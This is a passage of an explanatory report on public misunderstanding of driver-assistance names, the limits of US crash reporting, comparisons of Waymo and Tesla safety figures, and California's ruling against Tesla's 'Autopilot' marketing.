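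Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed about 200 regular users each of Super Cruise, Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Among Super Cruise users, 53% said they felt comfortable letting the system drive without having to watch the road, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users.

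Super Cruise owners were more overconfident than Autopilot owners in 2022, even though Autopilot was the name that had worried researchers most in 2018 and people unfamiliar with the systems had found the name Super Cruise much less suggestive. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) points to the design of the systems and to advertising. GM's television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song. The owners also differed in age and sex. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Most owners in both groups were men, while ProPILOT owners were about evenly split between men and women. The survey could not separate these influences, and owners who felt comfortable doing something did not necessarily do it.

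Journalists quote the third American survey most. In the summer of 2021, the market research company J.D. Power (2021) worked with MIT to give 4,000 American vehicle owners a one-question quiz, which asked them to pick the best of seven descriptions of a "fully automated, self-driving" vehicle. Only 37% chose one of the two answers that J.D. Power marked correct, and 55% chose descriptions of driver assistance. Among people who rated their own knowledge highly, 32% answered correctly, compared with 37% of those who said they knew nothing.

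J.D. Power also asked whether fully automated cars were already available to buy or lease. Nineteen per cent of owners said yes, as did 16% of Tesla owners, so Tesla owners were no more likely to make this mistake. By 2024 the overall figure was 16%, according to *Riding into the Future* (Boor, Rizk and colleagues, 2024).

Scores on the quiz have since improved, from 38% in 2023 to 43% in 2024. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled as Safety Concerns and Trust Gaps* (2026) reports a score of 58% for April 2026. Robotaxis spread to many more American cities in those years, which may explain the improvement, because a person who has seen a taxi with an empty driver's seat has a good idea of what full automation looks like. The survey did not test this explanation.

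### Did the surveys mark people fairly?

Koopman thought the J.D. Power quiz was so badly designed that its results were close to meaningless. In a Streetsblog USA opinion piece, *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, he pointed out that J.D. Power claimed to mark answers by SAE's definitions, but SAE does not define "self-driving" and advises against using the term. The standard therefore gives no grounds for marking down someone who applies the term to a Level 2 system. Koopman also objected to one of the two "correct" answers, in which the system does all the driving in some situations and never needs the driver. That describes Level 4, and SAE says it is incorrect to call a Level 4 feature fully automated.

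The share of owners who answered correctly in 2024 depends on which answers count as correct. Of the 3,000 owners who took part, 27% chose the description of a system that does all the driving everywhere, which is Level 5. Another 16% chose the Level 4 description, and 20% chose a system that does most of the driving in some situations but might ask the driver to take over, which is closest to Level 3. On a strict reading of SAE, only the Level 5 answer is correct, and the score is 27%. J.D. Power also counted Level 4, which makes it 43%. A more lenient marker would also accept Level 3, since the person in the driver's seat is not driving at that level according to SAE's own chart, and the score would be 63%.

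The quiz tested whether people knew what a phrase means and did not ask what they thought their own cars could do, so a wrong answer is not necessarily a sign of danger. Someone who thinks a "self-driving" car needs supervision has misunderstood the phrase but will still watch the road. The greater risk is a driver who believes their own car is fully automated, and that driver may be able to define the term perfectly. J.D. Power's question about what was on sale comes closer to measuring that belief, and far fewer people got it wrong.

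Some of the Ipsos survey has the same fault. Ipsos asked how much attention people must pay in "a self-driving car" or "a driverless car", and marked "full attention" as wrong. Thirty-one per cent gave that answer for the self-driving car and 29% for the driverless one. Some of them may have been thinking of a Tesla or of a test car with a safety driver, in which case their answer was reasonable. These errors are also cautious ones, so adding them to the dangerous ones overstates the risk.

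The questions about products are more reliable, because answers can be checked against each product's instructions. One exception is Drive Pilot, which Ipsos treated as an automated driving system that does not need the driver's full attention. Mercedes had earlier used the same name for a Level 2 system, which IIHS studied in a 2017 E-Class. A respondent who remembered that car and answered "full attention" would have been right about it, but Ipsos would have marked the answer wrong.

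Koopman's objection does not apply to the question about cars on sale in the UK, because Ipsos described the car in everyday words and did not rely on the term "self-driving". The questions about phones, television and sleep are also concrete enough to avoid the objection. Ipsos let people say they didn't know, an option missing from J.D. Power's seven answers. However, Moss and colleagues warn that their "correct" answers may not match the law.

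The answers depended on how Ipsos framed the question. Only 38% said that a driver using BlueCruise has full legal responsibility. But when Ipsos described a driver who reads a text message while using BlueCruise and whose car then bumps into the back of a coach, 64% held the driver primarily responsible. The two questions are not equivalent, because the text message gave people an obvious reason to blame the driver. Still, people who are confused by a brand name may have sound views about a specific situation.

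The 44% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many people hold a dangerous belief about Full Self-Driving. The 12% who thought it needs no attention and the 18% who thought the driver could use a phone are better estimates.

### What buyers learn from the seller

Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) avoided disputed labels in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* by testing people on what particular features do. They surveyed 3,466 drivers about adaptive cruise control and lane centring for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety charity. People who had bought their cars new rated their understanding of these features higher than used-car buyers did, but the two groups did equally well when tested. The researchers said both had "moderate but incomplete understanding".

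Fewer than one in six buyers, whether the car was new or used, said the seller had told them what conditions the systems need or when they might not work as expected. Almost three quarters had tried to learn about adaptive cruise control themselves, mostly by driving with it or reading the manual. Mason and colleagues recruited people through an online crowdsourcing platform, so the exact proportions may not apply to American drivers in general.

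Owning a car with adaptive cruise control seems to teach people little about where the system fails. Mason and colleagues cite work by DeGuzman and Donmez in which owners scored 52% on a test of how the system works, and people without it scored 47%. The two groups did about equally badly on its limitations.

Renters and borrowers get even less help. Most of those in the AAA survey whose car had these features used them, but few said anyone had talked to them about the features first, and renters were about half as likely as borrowers to say so. A driver who collects a hire car at an airport may have to work out a new system while driving on a motorway they don't know. Mason and colleagues also cite research in which nearly two in five drivers in fatal crashes were not their vehicle's registered owner.

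### Where the false beliefs come from

People learn much of what they know about automated cars without looking for it. In J.D. Power's 2021 survey, 51% said something they had read or heard had made them more interested in the subject, but only 29% had looked for information. Advertisements and headlines therefore have a good deal of influence.

In *Autonowashing* (2020), Liza Dixon, who studies how people interact with machines, named the problem after "greenwashing", the practice of making a product sound better for the environment than it is. Gizmodo Australia quotes her describing it as the gap between how the media and marketing present vehicle automation and what it can do, including how much human supervision it needs. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* uses the word more narrowly, for misleading presentation by manufacturers. Dixon's broader definition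 is more useful because buyers can get the same wrong idea from news coverage as from manufacturers.

Dixon supports the term with case studies but offers no scale for judging how far an advertisement overstates a product. The term also covers only exaggeration, though a company may have reasons to understate what its system can do, as Uber did in its dispute with California's regulator.

Executives add to the confusion when they predict what a car will do. In April 2019 Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, and said that a software update would turn cars customers already owned into robotaxis. Tesla's robotaxi service did not open until June 2025. A buyer who believed the forecast had good reason to think a new Tesla needed only a software update to drive itself, but until that update arrived, the owner had to watch the road. None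 of these surveys measured how much such promises affect what people believe.

News reports that warn about mistakes can also spread them. Streetsblog USA's *Most Drivers Can't Differentiate AVs and Driver Assistance Tech*, an article about the J.D. Power quiz, said that most vehicle owners think driver assistance makes their own car fully automated. J.D. Power had asked what a phrase means, not whether owners thought their own cars were fully automated. It separately found that fewer than one owner in five thought fully automated cars were available at all.

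Drivers may be persuaded most by their own experience of the car, because the system usually works. Suppose a system fails to detect one stationary vehicle in every 1,000. That failure rate would be far too high for a car with nobody watching, but about 90% of drivers who have each met 100 stationary vehicles will never have seen the system miss one. It is hard to persuade these drivers that their experience, though real evidence that the system copes, is too short to reveal the danger.

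Drivers can also miss the signs that a system is inactive or has not detected the vehicle ahead. In a second 2019 study, IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes E-Class and asked what its driver assistance was doing. Nearly everyone could tell when the car had detected a vehicle ahead. Most struggled to tell when it had not yet detected one because the vehicle was out of range, and a short briefing about the display did not solve this. The briefing helped people notice that lane centring was inactive, but they often still couldn't say why.

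### Do names change how people drive?

Teoh's experiment is good evidence that a name affects what people say is safe, and the British results on "Supervised" also suggest this. But neither Teoh nor Moss and colleagues watched anyone drive, and most of the people they questioned had probably never used the products. Dixon refers to studies suggesting that descriptions in the media and marketing affect how people later interact with automation, which makes an effect on driving plausible. But we can't tell from this how much a name alone would affect an owner who has driven the car for a year.

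The IIHS survey is closer to real driving, but it relied on owners' own accounts, and the three systems differed in much more than their names. Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving, while ProPILOT Assist required hands on the wheel but let drivers steer within the lane without switching off the lane centring. Either difference could affect how closely people supervise the car.

It is also hard to tell from a crash what the driver believed the car could do. In March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot went under the trailer of a lorry in Florida, and its driver died. The NTSB's preliminary investigation found that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel. IIHS mentioned the crash alongside its study of names, and its president said that Tesla's instruction to keep hands on the wheel "clearly hasn't reached everybody". The driver may not have known the instruction, or he may have known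 it and ignored it, and it is impossible to tell which from the position of his hands.

Drivers stop paying attention even when a system's name isn't misleading. The name of Volvo's Pilot Assist suggests only help, yet Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) found in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* that two of their three groups grew more distracted as they got used to it. False beliefs about what the car can do make inattention more likely, but boredom and habit can also cause it in drivers whose beliefs are accurate.

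Nordhoff and colleagues' interviews with Tesla users suggest that some drivers knowingly broke the rules, while others used the system in unsafe places because they were inexperienced or unsure of its limits. A clearer name for the system could help the second group, but the first group already knows what that name would convey. Interviews can't establish how many drivers belong to each group.

A direct test would be to lend the same model of car, under two different names, to two randomly chosen groups of drivers and record where they looked for several weeks. Even if the groups behaved alike, misleading names would still be unacceptable, because buyers are entitled to an accurate description of what they are paying for. Renaming a product also costs little, so the evidence on beliefs may be enough to justify it. But a new name can't be counted on to prevent many crashes. A camera that checks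 where the driver is looking can at least respond whether the driver thinks the car needs no help or knows that it does.

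## Why the crash figures of the two kinds are hard to compare

A driver who watches the road also improves the software's crash record. In a made-up example, a driver-assistance system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles, and its driver catches 99.9% of these errors, so the car crashes once every million miles. With nobody watching, the same car would crash once every 1,000 miles.

Suppose a robotaxi crashes once in 500,000 miles. Its crash rate makes it look half as safe as the supervised car, but its software can drive 500 times as far without needing a human to prevent a crash.

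A Level 2 crash rate depends on both the software and the driver, so it can hide large changes in either. If the software makes one dangerous error in 1,000 miles and drivers catch 99.9% of these errors, the car crashes once in a million miles. If the manufacturer then cuts errors to one in 10,000 miles, but drivers come to trust the car so much that they catch only 99% of them, the crash rate stays the same, because the software makes a tenth as many errors but drivers are ten times as likely to miss each one.

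### What companies have to report

Most public data on US crashes involving either kind of system come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The order currently requires 106 named companies to report certain crashes on public roads. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Companies have to report many more crashes for an automated driving system (ADS) than for a Level 2 system.

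| Result of the crash | Level 2 | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody died or went to hospital | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | No report | Within 5 days |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | No report | The following month |
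| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | No report | The following month, if the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

If a car using FSD (Supervised) runs into a parked van and does $8,000 of damage, Tesla doesn't have to report it unless an airbag goes off or someone goes to hospital. A robotaxi operator must report even a scrape against a bollard that does $300 of damage. Many robotaxi reports are of minor contacts like this. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported crashes changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

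The crash totals are misleading. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) projects about 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving systems and 3,704 for Level 2. Yet Waymo has only a few thousand cars, while millions of cars on American roads have Level 2 systems.

The version of NHTSA's crash-reporting rules that took effect in June 2025 introduced the $1,000 threshold for minor ADS crashes and ended most duplicate reports, so a fall in ADS reports after that date may reflect the new rules rather than safer driving. In May 2026, NHTSA asked to renew the rules for three years. One commenter wanted Level 2 systems removed from them, while Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting essential. NHTSA made no changes, and kept Level 2 because those reports had informed numerous investigations.

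#### What the reports leave out

NHTSA does not collect the number of miles each system has driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from its data alone. In May it declined to add mileage, saying the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It can still demand mileage from a company it is investigating.

Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about. A robotaxi operator monitors its own fleet. A manufacturer of private cars may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns that a company whose cars transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes simply because it hears about more. Tesla's cars transmit such data, so the company's high totals don't show that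 its systems are worse than those of a manufacturer that hears about few crashes.

NHTSA says some companies at times filed Level 2 systems as ADS, or ADS as Level 2, under earlier versions of the order. The agency says it is still working with them to correct the records.

Finally, a company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of what happened. NHTSA withholds them while its chief counsel considers the request. A manufacturer has some reason to hide the version, since competitors could use it to work out which releases perform badly. But without these details, an outsider can't tell which product was on, whether the driver was using it where it was meant to work, or what the car did.

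### Fatal crashes that the public record can't explain

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three fatal crashes that an investigation found in federal data. Tesla had reported that one of its systems was engaged in each crash, but redactions limited what the public could learn.

Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, had been matching news reports of fatal crashes to Tesla's redacted filings since at least September. Because Tesla hides the software version, Electrek often cannot tell whether Autopilot or FSD was on. A fault in one may not exist in the other, since basic Autopilot holds a lane and a speed, while FSD is meant to handle a whole journey.

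*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in New Jersey on August 22. A 2021 Model Y left the road, crossed the grass median, struck a tree and hit an oncoming Chevrolet, killing the Chevrolet's 68-year-old driver. Police reported that the Tesla's driver had lost control, and no news report mentioned driver assistance, but Tesla's filing listed the system as "Verified Engaged".

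Another crash, in Clute, Texas, killed a 23-year-old man in May. Police thought he might have had a medical episode. Tesla reported that the Model 3 was traveling at 104 mph with driver assistance engaged, according to Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash*. At that speed the driver may well have been pressing the accelerator, perhaps involuntarily, but the public filing doesn't show whether he was.

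The crashes with stationary Teslas are even harder to interpret. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) covers two in which the cars had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. In one, on Interstate 4 in Florida, a lorry ran into the back of a Model 3 and killed its driver. According to Electrek, the highway patrol did not know why the car had stopped. Tesla redacted the reason. The system might have started the chain of events by braking for something that wasn't there. But it is also designed to slow to a stop when a driver ignores its alarms, so it might have been responding to an emergency, such as the driver falling ill.

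These cases show that police and press accounts can miss the involvement of driver assistance. They are not enough to establish how common such crashes are, because Electrek searched for deaths in which a system was engaged and had no matching count of miles driven or of deaths with no system engaged. Among the Tesla driver-assistance crashes whose filings disclosed what the car was doing beforehand, Electrek found that the largest category was leaving the lane or the road. This gives investigators a useful lead, but the undisclosed cases might follow a different pattern.

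### Why "engaged" does not mean "caused"

NHTSA chose the 30-second window to allow for the time it takes to hand over control, and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on. At 70 mph a car covers more than 900 metres in 30 seconds. A driver could switch the system off, steer by hand for most of that distance and then crash, and the manufacturer would still have to report the crash. The order also counts a failed attempt to switch the system on.

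A driver can also override the system without switching it off. In July 2026 the NTSB found that the driver in a fatal Tesla crash had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Someone who checked only whether FSD was on before the crash would record this as a failure of FSD.

Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) compares a recent fatal crash with one in 2019 that later went before a jury. In both, the driver's foot was on the accelerator and the car was travelling far above the speed limit on a surface street.

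When a driver overrides the system before a crash, the system may still have contributed to it. The driver may have pressed the accelerator believing the car would still brake for an obstacle, and the manufacturer could have designed the system to switch off or warn more forcefully. Investigators have to ask whether the crash would have happened without the system, and whether a reasonable change to the system would have prevented it. To answer these questions, they need the pedal, steering and camera records from the seconds before impact.

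It is just as easy to leave out crashes that the system helped cause. If a system steers towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel half a second before impact, a count based only on the moment of collision would classify the crash as manual driving. The 30-second rule includes this crash, but it also includes many that the system had nothing to do with.

### What NHTSA's investigations have found

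NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot shows how much a crash total can shrink when each case is examined. The agency closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It set aside 489 of them, more than half, because the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or there was too little information to judge.

In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much it allowed them to do. Tesla had recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings, and when NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether that remedy was adequate.

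The agency also found that even Tesla, the manufacturer best placed to count its crashes, did not know about every Autopilot crash. The company mostly received data when an airbag or similar device had gone off, which happens in only about 18% of crashes reported to police. A crash could also damage the antenna the car needed to send the data.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 into whether FSD can detect when its cameras' view is too poor, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. According to NHTSA, Tesla reported a fatal November 2023 crash on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to that software the next day. Because the report came seven months after the crash, a comparison of companies' records in the spring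 of 2024 would have left out that death.

A second FSD investigation, from October 2025, covers cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA is also investigating the crash in which the NTSB found that the driver had overridden FSD. Such an investigation can establish that a system has a dangerous defect, even one that causes few crashes because drivers usually step in. But a buyer can't learn from it whether driving with the system on is safer than driving without it.

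### Waymo's results

Waymo publishes the best evidence on robotaxis. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
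|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions, treating the human rate as known. They show how far chance alone could move each result. The last row rests on three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Even if chance had doubled that number to six, the reduction would be about 90%.

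#### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo calculates a benchmark crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. In this benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Without an adjustment for location, a company could appear more than three times safer just by moving its cars from San Francisco to Phoenix.

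Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of injury crashes. This is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that it may not fit each city. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82% with it.

Counting crashes rather than crashed vehicles can distort a comparison even more. In 2022, American police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with the human rate for crashes would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look nearly twice as dangerous. Waymo uses the human rate for crashed vehicles in its comparisons.

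#### Where the reduction comes from

The improvement is very uneven across types of crash. These are the main types among crashes with a reported injury:

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
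| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the total includes those in which another driver ran into the back of a robotaxi. Careful software has only a limited ability to prevent a distracted driver from hitting the car from behind, although a car that brakes abruptly can make such a crash more likely. The table doesn't distinguish crashes caused only by the driver behind from those in which the robotaxi's braking played a part.

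Waymo's large reduction in junction crashes is easier to explain, because its cars have no human driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone, and they are designed to obey the speed limit. The human benchmark includes people who drive drunk, use phones and speed, as well as people in old cars. The results therefore support the claim that Waymo is safer than the present mix of human drivers, which is the relevant comparison for a city. They don't show how it compares with a sober, attentive person in a new car, and Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate the crash rate for such drivers.

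#### Who has checked the results

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, including one in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that covered the first 56.7 million miles. Peer review has not covered the newer figures, for 271.3 million miles, but anyone can download the data, match each crash to its federal report and repeat the calculation. Those reports still come from Waymo, which faces civil penalties if it leaves crashes out.

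The reinsurer Swiss Re tested the claim with insurance data. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Insurance claims don't depend on whether the police attended, so they are a good check on the crash reports. But Waymo took part in this study too, and nobody outside the company has the same access to its records.

Waymo's results also have gaps. If Waymo cannot get the police report on a severe crash before publication, it marks the crash "unknown" and leaves it out of the serious-injury count until the report arrives. It does not adjust for time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night. It also publishes no separate result for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven in the US, so average human drivers would have only about three deaths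 over Waymo's distance.

Press accounts sometimes make the comparison sound closer than it is. Quartz (2026) described the humans as driving "identical routes", but Waymo weights crash rates by area. It also reported analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. We can't infer from the results how the cars would do on a rural road in snow.

In September, Waymo announced that its cars had prevented injuries to at least 841 people. That is the estimated number of injury crashes avoided, counting one injured person per crash. It also assumes that average human drivers would otherwise have driven every mile its cars drove, including those without a passenger, but some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home. Still, at Waymo's injury-crash rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced to cancel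 out the benefit.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla has published much less about its driverless service. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in Austin from June 2025 to January 2026 over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Fortune found this rate four times worse than that of human drivers, using Tesla's own human baseline.

The comparison is a fair challenge to Tesla, but it measures crash risk poorly. With only 14 crashes, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about one crash in 34,000 miles to one in 105,000. Fortune's mileage is based on paid miles, which leave out driving between passengers, so the real rate is probably lower. The federal reporting rules for ADS crashes also cover minor contacts that a human driver might never report.

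For much of that period an employee rode in the cars, so some of these miles also reflect the combined performance of a person and the software. Fortune called the result Tesla's "autopilot safety record", using the name of a Level 2 product for a robotaxi service. A reader who owns a Tesla could easily think the record describes their own car.

### Tesla's "7x safer"

Tesla advertises seven times fewer major collisions with FSD (Supervised), a claim often shortened to "7x safer". In figures Tesla published in late 2025, cars using the system travelled about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or similar restraint goes off, and attributes it to FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact.

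FSD may well help some drivers, but its collision rate is compared with a baseline that covers the whole country's driving, and drivers don't use FSD on a random sample of roads. Suppose human drivers have 0.5 major collisions per million miles on motorways and 2 on other roads. If a third of all driving is on motorways, the average is 1.5. If 90% of the miles driven with a system are on motorways, its rate would be 0.65 even if it had no effect on safety. Its maker could truthfully advertise that its users have less than half as many major collisions per mile as the average driver.

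Tesla gives a separate figure for driving off highways, where it claims five times fewer collisions. That answers part of the objection, and suggests that the mix of roads does affect the overall figure. But it doesn't account for drivers who take over because heavy rain has started or a junction looks confusing, which leaves FSD with the easy miles and moves the difficult ones to manual driving. If a driver crashes ten seconds after taking over, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving.

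Vehicle age also affects the comparison, because the average American car is more than a decade old and lacks much of a new Tesla's safety equipment. The Swiss Re study allows a rough estimate of the effect. Waymo's rate of property-damage claims was 12% of the rate for all human-driven cars and 14% of the rate for recent models, which implies that recent models had about 14% fewer claims than the average car. The same calculation gives 20% fewer claims for bodily injury. These are claims for damage to others, so the effect on airbag crashes may be different, but a newer car alone seems unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

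A better baseline would be Teslas driven manually with the automatic safety features on. Tesla publishes a crash figure for these cars too, and FSD's advantage over it is much smaller than sevenfold. Manual driving and FSD use still differ in where and when they happen.

The definition of a crash can make Tesla look less safe by comparison. Human drivers don't report many of their collisions, so a baseline from police records makes them look safer than they are. But NHTSA found that Tesla also misses some crashes, when a car can't transmit. Outsiders can't tell which error is larger because Tesla, unlike Waymo, doesn't release data on the individual crashes and miles behind its safety claim.

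Waymo's and Tesla's airbag figures provide almost no evidence of which company's software is better. Airbags go off in Waymo's own cars about once in 20 million miles, a quarter as often as Tesla reports for FSD (Supervised). But Waymo's figure covers city streets in five areas, while Tesla's includes highways, where speeds are higher and crashes are fewer. Tesla's figure also leaves out every collision that an owner prevented by intervening.

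### Does Level 2 prevent crashes at all?

Insurance data provide a check that doesn't depend on a manufacturer's own count. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, compares claims for cars of the same model with different equipment. In 2024, HLDI and IIHS published studies of Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that Level 2 assistance prevented crashes beyond those the cars' other safety features already prevented.

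Automatic emergency braking works whether or not Level 2 is on, and Waymo estimates that it prevents about 50% of crashes in which the equipped car hits the one in front. A manufacturer that compares a new Level 2 car with an old car that has neither feature may be crediting Level 2 for crashes that emergency braking prevented.

The insurance studies are also limited because claims don't record whether Level 2 was on. If owners use it for 10% of their miles and it halves their crashes on those miles, total claims fall by only 5%, which is hard to detect among the other differences between drivers. The studies are good evidence against a large benefit from the systems they covered, but those were older and meant mainly for highways, so the studies are weak evidence about FSD.

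Insurance data could be used to test Tesla's claim that FSD prevents six out of seven collisions. If the claim is true and owners used FSD for half their miles, their total collisions would fall by about 43%. An insurer with enough customers would almost certainly notice a fall that large.

### What a fair comparison would need

The best way to find out whether a car buyer would crash less with Level 2 than without it would be an experiment. A manufacturer that sells the feature by subscription could give it to randomly chosen owners for several months, then compare their crashes with those of owners who didn't get it, counting every crash whether the system was on or off. Because every mile would count, drivers couldn't distort the result by using the system only on easy roads or taking over just before a crash. A hundred thousand cars would drive about 100 million miles in a month.

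A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis needs every operator to publish the kind of data Waymo does. It would need driverless miles by area, road type and time of day, crashes counted above the same threshold, and the crash rate of human drivers on the same streets. Operators should separately report miles driven with an employee on board. An independent body would also need access to enough of the original recordings to check that operators had not missed or misclassified crashes.

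It is harder to tell whether a Level 2 system could drive without its human, because its crash record contains little of the evidence needed. The manufacturer would have to disclose how often drivers took over, on what roads and with which version of the software, and use simulation to estimate which takeovers had prevented a crash. Many would turn out to have been made out of caution or impatience. Even with a good estimate, the company would need driverless miles to test what the car does when the system can't continue driving.

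NHTSA could require much of this. It plans to turn the Standing General Order into a permanent regulation, and the public could then argue for mileage reporting and disclosure of the software version. Until it has mileage data, the agency can learn that a car crashed with a particular system on, but not whether that system crashes more often than another.

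## Laws on what a car may be called

Several governments now restrict how a company may describe a car that needs a driver to supervise it. Some ban particular words, and others ban any claim that would mislead a buyer. Regulators can judge an advertisement under these rules without any mileage data.

| Place | Rule | Test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No misleading names or advertising for Level 2 features | Would a reasonable person think the car was autonomous? | Tesla has stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there |
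| Great Britain | Eight restricted terms, and a ban on confusing marketing | Is the term on the list? If not, is the marketing likely to confuse drivers? | Due to start on January 7, 2027 |
| Germany | No misleading names, a point the transport ministry pressed in talks on EU approval | Does the system take over the whole driving task? | Tesla has renamed FSD (Supervised) in Europe |
| China | Limits on names and advertising words | Does the wording suggest that the car can drive itself? | Manufacturers switched to "assisted driving" in 2025 |
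| United States | Proposed ban on misleading claims, with a notice to buyers | Would a reasonable consumer think the system needs no supervision? | Proposed in a House bill in May 2026 |

### California's case against Tesla

A California law passed in 2022 forbids manufacturers and dealers from naming or describing a Level 2 feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think it makes the car autonomous. The state's case against Tesla concerned advertising that began in May 2021, before the law passed. Tesla's website then used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

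The DMV, the state agency that had challenged Uber in 2016, argued that cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared, and still could not. In November 2023 it filed accusations against Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state. An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025. The judge concluded that both names were misleading and broke state law, and proposed suspending both licences for 30 days.

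The California DMV, which had the final say on the penalty, adopted the judge's findings on December 16, 2025, but permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence, as it announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the DMV asked for no further change to that name.

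Tesla has long defended its marketing by saying that its warnings were clear. It said it had always told drivers that Autopilot was an assistance system and that they had to pay attention at all times (Fortune, 2016). It also published an online survey of 675 owners in Germany and said that 98% understood what Autopilot does and what its limits are, according to another Fortune report (2016).

The survey is a weak answer to a complaint about advertising. Owners have seen the car's alerts and could read the manual, but advertisements also reach people who have seen neither. Even owners who know the rule may not follow it. A warning is also less effective when the same company says on its website that the driver need not do anything.

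The name "Autopilot" is easier to defend than "Full Self-Driving Capability", because an aircraft's autopilot doesn't replace the pilot. Someone who knows this might take the name as a reminder to stay alert. But most car buyers haven't had the kind of training that teaches pilots what their autopilot can't do.

In February 2026 the DMV confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and neither suspension took effect (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)). The change the state wanted came almost five years after the advertising began, and everyone who bought a Tesla in California in the meantime could have seen the old names.

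### Great Britain's two offences

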